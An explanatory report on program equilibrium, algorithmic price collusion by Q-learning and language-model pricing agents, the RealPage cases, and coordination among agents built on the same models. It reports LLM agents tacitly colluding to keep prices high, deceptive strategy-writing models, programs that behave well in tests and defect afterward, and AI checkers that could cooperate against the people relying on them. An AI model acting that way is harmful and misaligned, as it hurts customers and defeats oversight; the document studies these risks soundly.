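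*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that simulates its opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop. With a small probability e, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a chance e of ending at every step. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. With e at 5 percent, this takes 19 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

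A program that always defects gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, so on average it earns

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e

Constant defection earns 1.2 when e is 5 percent, and it earns less than the 3 from cooperation as long as e is below one half.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that cooperates with probability q earns

1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q²

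With these payoffs, full cooperation (q = 1) is the best choice only if e is at most one third. If e is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six earns 3.02, which is more than it would earn by always cooperating. This hardly matters in practice, because a sensible designer would choose a much smaller e.

Simulation-based and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld showed in the 2022 note. A simulator copies whatever FairBot does, so FairBot is in the same position as when it meets a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates too, if its second test allows for the simulator's occasional outright cooperation. Two companies can therefore choose different methods independently and still get 3 each. The copy-matching program defects against all of these programs.

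With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If e is 5 percent, each simulated program starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so ten levels down there would be more than 600. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels to run. Anyone who controls the source of those numbers can therefore influence all the players. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without a shared source, simulation can't sustain every outcome that copy-matching can.

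### Stable but unfair

Reading code makes many outcomes stable besides cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a type of result that describes everything that can happen in equilibrium. An outcome is a program equilibrium if the players' choices can produce it and it gives each player at least the payoff that player could secure if all the others tried to minimize it. Each program carries out its part of the agreed outcome if all the programs' texts match, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one.

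Each delivery company can secure 1 by defecting. All of these outcomes are therefore stable:

| A cooperates | B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 |
| 60% of the time | Always | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| A third of the time | Always | 4.33 | 1 |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |

The second row is Oesterheld's example from the interview. B always cooperates, and A defects 40 percent of the time. B can't get a better deal by switching programs, because A's program will defect if B submits any other program, and B would then get at most 1.

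Stronger threats can support even worse outcomes. Suppose a company can also block the street, losing 1 itself and leaving the other company with nothing. Without programs that read code, neither company would block the street, because doing so always leaves it worse off than any other choice. But A can submit a program that cooperates only 5 percent of the time if B's program always cooperates, and blocks the street otherwise. If B complies, it gets 0.15, which is more than the 0 it would get by refusing, and A gets 4.9 without having to carry out the threat.

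In this example, B gets less than the 1 it would have gotten if neither program could read the other. Program equilibrium therefore replaces the problem of trust with one of bargaining, and which stable outcome the companies reach depends on the terms each can insist on.

### When commitments clash

Each company may insist on the deal that favors it. Suppose A's program accepts only the outcome that gives A 3.8 and B 1.8, and B's program accepts only the reverse. Each program treats the other as a deviation, so both defect and each company gets 1, even though both programs work exactly as their owners intended. If both programs threaten to block the street instead, each company gets −1.

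Commitments can clash even when both sides value cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player could split 60 units equally with another or keep them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy called for. Each strategy played every other strategy in both roles, and also played a copy of itself.

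Two strategies meant to protect cooperation took everything from each other. Cooperation Coalition refused to share with anyone who was too generous to selfish players, and Chivalry was too generous by that rule. Chivalry treated each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer, so it took everything from the coalition, which took from unconditional sharers.

Glass's scoring gives each additional unit less value than the one before, so a player gains about five times as much by receiving half as it loses by giving half away. The best strategy, which shared only with those who would share with it, earned about 59 points. The unconditional sharer earned 48, and the strategy that always took everything earned 40. The ranking depends on which strategies take part, and the selfish one would have scored higher in a tournament with more unconditional sharers. A strategy also has to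 be easy to read, because if the language model mistakes a cooperative strategy for a selfish one, its owner loses about five times as much as by sharing with the wrong player.

### Making a clash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* reduces the damage from a conflict without deciding who should win. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it as a change to the players' programs that leaves no player worse off, whatever programs they started with, and makes at least one better off in some cases.

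For example, both companies could add this clause to their programs: "If both of us are about to block the street, and the other program also has this clause, defect instead." Each company then gets 1 instead of −1 when the two threats clash, and the clause changes nothing in every other case. Neither company has to give up its demand or its threat, so each can accept the clause while still hoping to win.

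The companies also don't have to agree on which equilibrium they would otherwise have reached. This is the main attraction of the approach in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), which builds on earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues. A game with several equilibria is hard to compare with another game because nobody knows which equilibrium the players will reach. But it is sometimes possible to show, without knowing this, that one game turns out better for everyone than another.

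The improvement is modest. In the example it brings the companies back to 1 each, not 3, and it doesn't make the terms fairer. The guarantee also holds only if the two programs are otherwise unchanged when the clause is added. If clashes become less harmful, a company may decide to make tougher demands, which could lead to more clashes.

### Is this the code that will run?

All these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that runs. If company A can show B a cooperative program and then run a different one, A can get 5 again. A digital signature can prove that A published the code, but not that A is running it, just as a valid signature on a car's message doesn't prove that the car's reported position is correct.

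Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Suppose each player submits a single program, rather than choosing among several at random, and can always replace it with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Then the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which for the delivery companies means mutual defection.

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having one computer receive and run all the programs. The companies then have to trust its operator, and a fault in the computer affects them both. Testing the other program is an alternative, but it works only if that program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. Otherwise, the program can cooperate in every test and defect afterward.

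In practice, players will often have only partial knowledge of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight fixed programs. Each program received an imperfect signal about which of the eight it faced, and cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

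| Confidence required to cooperate | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

With signals based on how the programs behave and a required confidence of 80 percent, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The jump was probably this sharp partly because there were few programs and they all required the same confidence. The result still suggests that cooperation doesn't need complete transparency unless the programs demand certainty. Duclaux and colleagues also see this as a warning, because AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same information to cooperate against the people relying on them.

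### A flaw in every copy

Players who use the same program also share its weakness. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. When every program could read the others perfectly, all the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation. In most of them, FairBot survived alongside two programs that were more trusting than it was. As long as everyone cooperates, these programs earn as much as FairBot, so selection doesn't remove them.

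A newly arrived constant defector can easily exploit unconditional cooperators. A population running the simulations' version of tit for tat resists constant defectors, but another of the eight programs can exploit it. That program gets a payoff of 3 from every encounter, while the members of the population get 2 from each other. None of the eight could score higher against FairBot than FairBot scores against itself.

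FairBot's safety depends on its proof checker. If a bug made the checker accept one false proof, an attacker who found it could exploit every company that used the same checker. FairBots can use somewhat different systems of logic and still cooperate, so companies could reduce this risk by using checkers written by different teams.

Copy-matching programs don't allow such variety. They also make a bug hard to fix, because the first company to correct it no longer has an exact copy, so all the others will defect against that company. Everyone would have to install the correction at the same moment.

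### Language models that write and read programs

Program equilibrium belongs to a wider field called cooperative AI. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a research agenda based on four things that help agents cooperate: understanding each other, communicating, making commitments and having suitable institutions. Reading another agent's code helps with understanding it, and submitting code for others to read is a way to make a commitment.

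Until recently, programs were bad at analyzing unfamiliar code. Glass recounts that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models have made this approach more practical because they can both read and write programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models understand strategies written as code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 percent of the programs. It still answered correctly for 84 percent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by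 name. Newer models would probably do better, but the test involved only one very simple opponent, and predicting what a program will do against a program that is also trying to predict it is much harder.

In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some copies had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could read its opponent's code while playing. The copies then saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, ten times in all.

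The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often but didn't earn much more than those opponents. The cooperative models lost a few points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if successful types became more common. They found that either cooperative or deceptive models could take over and remain stable.

Cooperation fared worse in a second game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses two points. The models that only tried to maximize their own score displaced both other types.

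The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play, which can sustain cooperation between people too. The experiment shows that language models can write programs that cooperate, but is weak evidence that they would in Tennenholtz's setting, where the programs meet only once and so have no past moves to respond to.

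Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used a language model to write the best response to another agent's code, then improve that response based on its scores and on tests of whether it ran correctly. The method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. These tasks reward agents for coordinating, so they test whether a model can understand its partner's code but not whether it would resist a chance to gain at its partner's expense.

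## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate because each can predict how the other will respond. Pricing programs may cooperate in a similar way just by watching each other's prices, but their owners' customers then pay higher prices.

Suppose two shops sell similar products to the same 1,000 potential customers, and each item costs $1 to supply. Each shop can charge about $1.47 or about $1.92. Their daily profits, with shop A's first, are:

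| | B charges $1.92 | B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $1.92** | $337, $337 | $118, $368 |
| **A charges $1.47** | $368, $118 | $223, $223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both shops charge $1.47 and earn $223, although both could earn $337. The figures follow from a demand model that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In that model, $1.47 is the equilibrium price for two sellers who compete only once, and a monopolist who owned both shops would charge $1.92.

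If both shops switch to the high price, together they gain about $230 a day. But the number of customers who buy something falls from about 940 to 730, and those who still buy pay 45 cents more. Altogether, the customers lose about $390 a day, or $1.70 for every dollar the shops gain.

Whether cooperation is good therefore depends on how it affects people outside the agreement. Two delivery companies that spread their vans over the day escape the same kind of dilemma, and other people on the street probably benefit too. But when shops escape it, their customers lose more than the shops gain. This is why the law forbids competitors to agree on prices, deliberately leaving them in the dilemma.

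Sellers who compete every day may not need an agreement to keep prices high. When both charge $1.92, A can earn the most that day by cutting its price to $1.66, which earns it $412 instead of $337. But if B then returns to $1.47 for good, A earns about $114 less on every later day than if both had stayed at $1.92. Fear of this response can keep both prices high without any promise or message. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Antitrust authorities have mostly tolerated it, partly because they thought people would rarely manage it.

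### Learning prices by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs can learn tacit collusion by themselves. Two sellers set prices at the same time, over and over. The share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and 2 measures the quality of each product. The smaller the number 0.25, the more alike the products are and the more customers switch over a small price difference. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing.

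Each seller used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimated values and corrects it by trial and error. In every period, the program did the following:

1. It looked up the two prices from the previous period. Each seller had 15 possible prices, so there were 225 combinations.
2. For that combination, it found the estimated value of each of the 15 prices it could charge next. The whole table had 3,375 entries.
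3. It charged either the price with the highest value or a random one. In the main experiment, it chose at random every time at first, 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2 percent after a million.
4. It observed its profit and updated the entry it had just used:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

The last term lets the program learn that a price profitable now can lead to a worse situation later. The programs had no access to the demand formula, exchanged no messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

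Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with each group of settings. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They then calculated

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 percent under full competition and 100 percent if the sellers do as well as a monopolist. It averaged 85 percent in the main experiment, or about $320 a day for each shop in the example. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

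Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had not learned to compete. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a price cut, the profit gain became small. It also fell to 16 percent when the programs weighted next period's profit at only 35 percent of today's. The programs therefore came close to competing when collusion made no sense, which suggests that the high prices were not just a failure to learn.

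### What happened after a forced price cut

The researchers also forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions that had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program responded in the next period by cutting its price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Both then gradually raised their prices, and in most sessions they were back at the old level after five to seven periods.

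The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and it typically lowered the profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent, with future profits discounted. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign of punishment, because programs that were drifting back to their usual prices would not be expected to go lower first.

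### Would this work in a real market?

One objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With one typical group of settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and their owners would lose money on random prices for much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that companies could train their programs in simulations first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain immediately fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. But the programs regained much of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

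A faster algorithm weakens the objection further. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a method that can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months if the programs set prices every five minutes. In 36 percent of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the other simulations with high prices, a price cut would typically have raised profits by only hundredths of a percent.

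The market in the experiment was also much simpler than a real one. Calvano and colleagues changed one feature at a time and found smaller but still substantial profit gains:

| Change to the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

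Real markets combine several of these changes. A lasting rise or fall in one seller's costs would also make its price changes harder to interpret, because a rival could not tell whether the seller had cut its price to take customers or because its supplies had become cheaper. Calvano and colleagues left this problem for later research.

They also acknowledged that coordination may be easier when both sellers use the same type of program. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning, the type used in the experiment, is important or widespread in commercial pricing. The experiment is best read as proof that tacit collusion doesn't require human planning, but weak evidence of how often it happens.

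### Punishment or a price cut never tried?

A program may also keep its price high because it has never found that a lower price would be more profitable. Some economists call this *spurious* collusion, to distinguish it from *genuine* collusion, in which punishment for price cuts keeps prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs that stop experimenting can lock in high prices, and calculates a minimum probability that they will.

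Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, argue that researchers have misread the forced-cut test. They switched off learning in trained programs and found several possible explanations for the return to high prices, so the return does not by itself show that punishment holds prices up. When they paired frozen programs from different sessions, coordination fell by 80 percent. They conclude that the apparent punishment deters only price cuts that no sensible seller would choose, and that high prices last because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

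This is a serious challenge, but the earlier experiment provides some evidence against it. Calvano and colleagues calculated that in about half of the main sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own, so the programs were not overlooking a profitable price cut. Both mechanisms may well occur, even with the same algorithm. Customers pay too much in either case, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes, but a regulator who wants to lower prices needs to know which mechanism is keeping them high.

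### Similar programs making the same mistake

Programs that ignore their rivals altogether can also end up with high prices. Suppose both shops charge $1.47 and each program tries $1.92 to see how customers react:

| | Items sold per day | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 471 | $223 |
| Only one shop tests the high price | 128 | $118 |
| Both shops test it on the same day | 365 | $337 |

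If only one program tests the high price of $1.92, it loses customers to the cheaper seller. If both test it on the same day, customers have nowhere cheaper to go, so each program wrongly estimates that price hardly affects demand, and both keep charging $1.92. This happens without either program punishing the other or needing any information about it.

Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai reported a similar result in 2021 with a common learning method simpler than the Q-learning in the earlier experiment. Their programs sometimes tested prices in a correlated way, which raised prices above the competitive level. This is a correlated failure for customers, though sellers profit from it. Testing prices at independent random times would let each program measure how customers respond when only its own price changes.

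### Software at German gas stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became common.

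Comparing stations with and without the software could be misleading. For example, a station might buy it because new competition has cut into its profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a decision for the whole brand is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported these effects on margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays:

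| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Stations with competitors, on average | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

Margins rose only when both rivals adopted the software, which suggests that it reduced competition between them. If it had raised margins by cutting costs or predicting demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors and those that adopted alone. The 28 percent increase is in the margin, not the price of fuel. On a margin of 8 cents a liter, it would add a little over 2 cents to the price.

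The study doesn't show how the software reduced competition. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, they may have made the same mistakes, or both stations may have bought their software from one supplier that coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, discuss this last possibility in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

### Language models that avoid price wars

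Language models can set prices without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each model received its costs, up to 100 periods of past prices and results, and its own notes from the previous period, then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that its competitor was a computer.

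The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they stressed that the model should not undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but they rose further with the first, and total profits came close to those of a monopolist. A few prices even exceeded the monopoly price, which hurts customers without helping the sellers.

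Even without the second version of the instructions, the model could state that lower prices attract customers, so a small change of emphasis was enough to affect prices. A shop owner could therefore write innocent instructions that a lawyer would find nothing wrong with and still get collusive prices.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether the models' written reasoning affected the prices they set. They reset the runs to an early period, replaced the models' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the models set prices again. The new prices were substantially higher. Concern about price wars therefore contributes to high prices, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

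Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, so better reasoning had not removed the problem. This makes sense, because high prices benefit the sellers whose profits the models are trying to maximize.

The number of sellers matters more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language models that gave future profits a high weight:

| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
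|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Coordination took longer with three sellers than with two, although the final price was higher. Coordination almost disappeared with five sellers. Prices were lower when one seller cared less about future profits than the other, because the threat of a later price war deters an impatient seller less.

Language models failed to collude with Q-learning programs, which could not interpret the prices the models set to signal cooperation. These runs lasted only 1,000 periods, which is short for Q-learning, so longer runs might have ended differently. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when sellers used different pricing agents, so variety doesn't always prevent collusion. It probably helps only if the programs respond to prices in incompatible ways.

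### One supplier for many landlords

Competitors can also let the same company recommend their prices. RealPage is the largest US supplier of pricing software for apartment buildings. In August 2024, the federal government and several states sued it, accusing it of helping landlords avoid competition. The plaintiffs added six landlords as defendants in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected confidential information from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage allegedly used this information to train its software's models and to recommend rents for each landlord's apartments. Rules called "guardrails" allegedly overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up.

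If a building had too little history of its own, the software could estimate demand using data from another building. Two competing landlords could therefore have set rents with the same data. The Justice Department also alleged that landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings, and that they and RealPage used the phrase "a rising tide" to describe how the software moved rents together.

A supplier in this position resembles a common controller. It can recommend high prices to both sellers from the first day, whereas two separate programs would first have to learn that high prices benefit both. Landlords can reject a recommendation, but a landlord has less reason to do so if it expects its competitors to accept theirs.

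Some evidence suggests that pricing software also makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn (Fisher 2025). Better forecasts may also tempt cartel members to undercut one another when they expect high demand. But a landlord can get much of the benefit of faster adjustment from its own records and public listings, without its competitors' confidential data.

### How the RealPage cases ended

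RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use confidential data from competing landlords.
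- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- The existing models can't estimate effects for areas smaller than a state.
- Any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance for three years.

The judgment lasts seven years but, according to Mondaq, can end after four if the Justice Department no longer considers it necessary. Critics thought it too weak. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," the antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner told Common Dreams. The objection is reasonable, because competing landlords can still buy recommendations from one supplier, and similar models with similar public data may produce similar rents. But removing current confidential data and the one-sided guardrails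 should make it harder for landlords to keep rents high together.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. The money would come to about $440 per apartment before legal fees if it went only to tenants of the about 820,000 apartments managed by Greystar, one of the landlords. Other landlords' tenants can also claim, so most payments will probably be much smaller.

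Some government cases continue. In July 2026, a judge allowed the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and four states to seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents covered by the renters' settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In September, other states were arguing that the federal settlement did not end their claims.

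### What the law can reach

The three routes to high prices call for different remedies:

| Route | What the sellers share | What could disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | Quick access to each other's prices | More sellers, or programs that respond to prices differently |
| Common supplier | A pricing model and sometimes confidential data | Limits on sharing data and on features that align prices |
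| Similar mistakes | Programs that test prices together and ignore rivals | Testing prices at independent random times |

Current law deals best with cases where competitors share a supplier of pricing software. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a contract with a supplier can be evidence of one. But using the same software isn't automatically illegal. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued were no longer arguing on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another.

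The RealPage settlements leave it unclear which uses of pricing algorithms are illegal, because no court decided whether the company had broken the law and a settlement does not set a precedent. The Justice Department has continued to set limits through settlements. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge would forbid the company to agree with competitors, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. New York has gone further and banned algorithmic pricing in the rental market. RealPage asked a court to block that law, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap.

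European Union law forbids both agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system, Eturas, whose operator had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court ruled that judges could presume an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting the message. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission also warned competitors against sharing sensitive information through a common pricing algorithm.

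Neither legal system has a clear answer to programs that independently learn to charge high prices. Both generally allow a company to observe its competitors' prices and respond to them, which is all that two Q-learning programs do. But owners can't simply blame their software. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

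Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in simulated markets, which they can't do with human managers. The tests could show how high prices go and whether more sellers would bring them down, even while researchers disagree about why they stay high. But under current law, high prices in a simulation would not prove that sellers had an agreement, so legislators would have to decide whether to restrict programs based on the prices they produce.

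## Agents built on the same language models

Two pricing agents that run on the same language model may settle on similar prices without communicating, because they tend to respond alike to the same situation. Many agents now run on a small number of models, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. Responding alike helps agents that have to match each other's choices but can't communicate. But when one agent makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too.

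### Naming the same city

Suppose two people in separate rooms each name a city, and they win a prize only if they name the same one. People do much better than chance because they pick a city that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave tasks like this to 301 people and 16 language models. They asked 12 questions, such as naming a city, a color or a letter, and put each question to each model 50 times, with no shared memory. One version of the task only required a valid answer, one rewarded matching a partner, and one rewarded differing from a partner. The table shows the chance that two partners gave the same answer.

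| | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of one model were the best at giving matching answers and the worst at giving different ones. The models adapted their answers to the task, so habit alone does not explain this. They answered "1" about 6 percent of the time when any positive number would do, but 79 percent of the time when they were rewarded for matching.

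Similarity between agents can help more when failing to coordinate leaves an agent badly off. In a *stag hunt*, everyone gains most by hunting a stag together, but anyone who hunts it without the others does badly, and there is a safe alternative. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, without messages, groups drawn from four model families never cooperated, while groups from a single family cooperated 52 percent of the time. Allowing one-word messages raised the single-family figure to 100 percent and greatly increased cooperation in the mixed groups, so communication can partly make up for differences between agents.

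Agents that make the same choices as each other may still choose differently from people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered similar questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly chose 2000, followed by 1981, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often reasoned at length before picking the first option. The models did better when they were asked to choose as a person from Nottingham would.

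### When agents need to differ

Two search drones should usually fly to different valleys. If they run the same model and have the same information, they will both choose the same valley. To choose differently, they need either randomness or a difference between them, like the transponder addresses used to break ties between two aircraft.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies of the same model in single-round games without communication, telling each copy that the other player was running the same model. Joint results were scored from −1 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), with 0 representing an equilibrium without coordination. Several small models did well in games that reward matching actions but scored below −0.5 in games that reward different actions. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the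 games.

Larger groups were harder. In games between teams of two or three agents, most of the small models scored below 0 once each agent had three actions to choose from. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the frontier models in teams because of the cost.

Ballestero and colleagues found that a simple procedure reduces unwanted matches. When they asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model gave the same answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when they were only rewarded for differing. Assigning roles in advance, such as numbering the drones and sending drone 1 to the left valley, is even simpler, but it works only in situations the designer foresaw.

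### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a convention of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model into a population and repeatedly paired two at random. Both agents in a pair picked one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

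The agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference for them at the start. The bias arose from how agents responded to mixed records of success and failure, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal it.

Agents that refuse to follow a convention can also overturn it. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used a different letter, the rest of the population switched. It took fewer of these agents when the established letter was one that populations seldom settled on by themselves. Somebody who controlled enough agents could therefore change a convention without access to the others.

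Agents that follow separately developed conventions may clash when they meet. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two models clashed because they had learned opposite rules for yielding to an emergency vehicle. The vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road, and each model chose an action such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure when the two moves conflicted and blocked the vehicle's path.

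The study compared this pair with two models that had no such training, but not with two trained on the same convention, so the extra training may have caused some of the failures. The opposite rules are still clearly the main cause. Agents like those in the letter game might have settled on one side after several encounters, but an ambulance needs a clear path at the first encounter.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

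Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that every firm can end up worse off when all firms use the same hiring algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

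Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. In both cases, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. The average value of each firm's hire, with firm A's first, is then:

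| | B uses a recruiter | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses a recruiter** | 6.21, 6.21 | 6.14, 6.38 |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 6.38, 6.14 | 6.18, 6.18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms use the algorithm, although both would do better with recruiters.

This happens because, if both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm has its own recruiter, it hires the top remaining candidate on a separate ranking. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is better on average than the second choice on either. A separate ranking can also lead the firm to hire a good candidate whom the first ranking put last, while a mistake in a shared ranking affects both hires.

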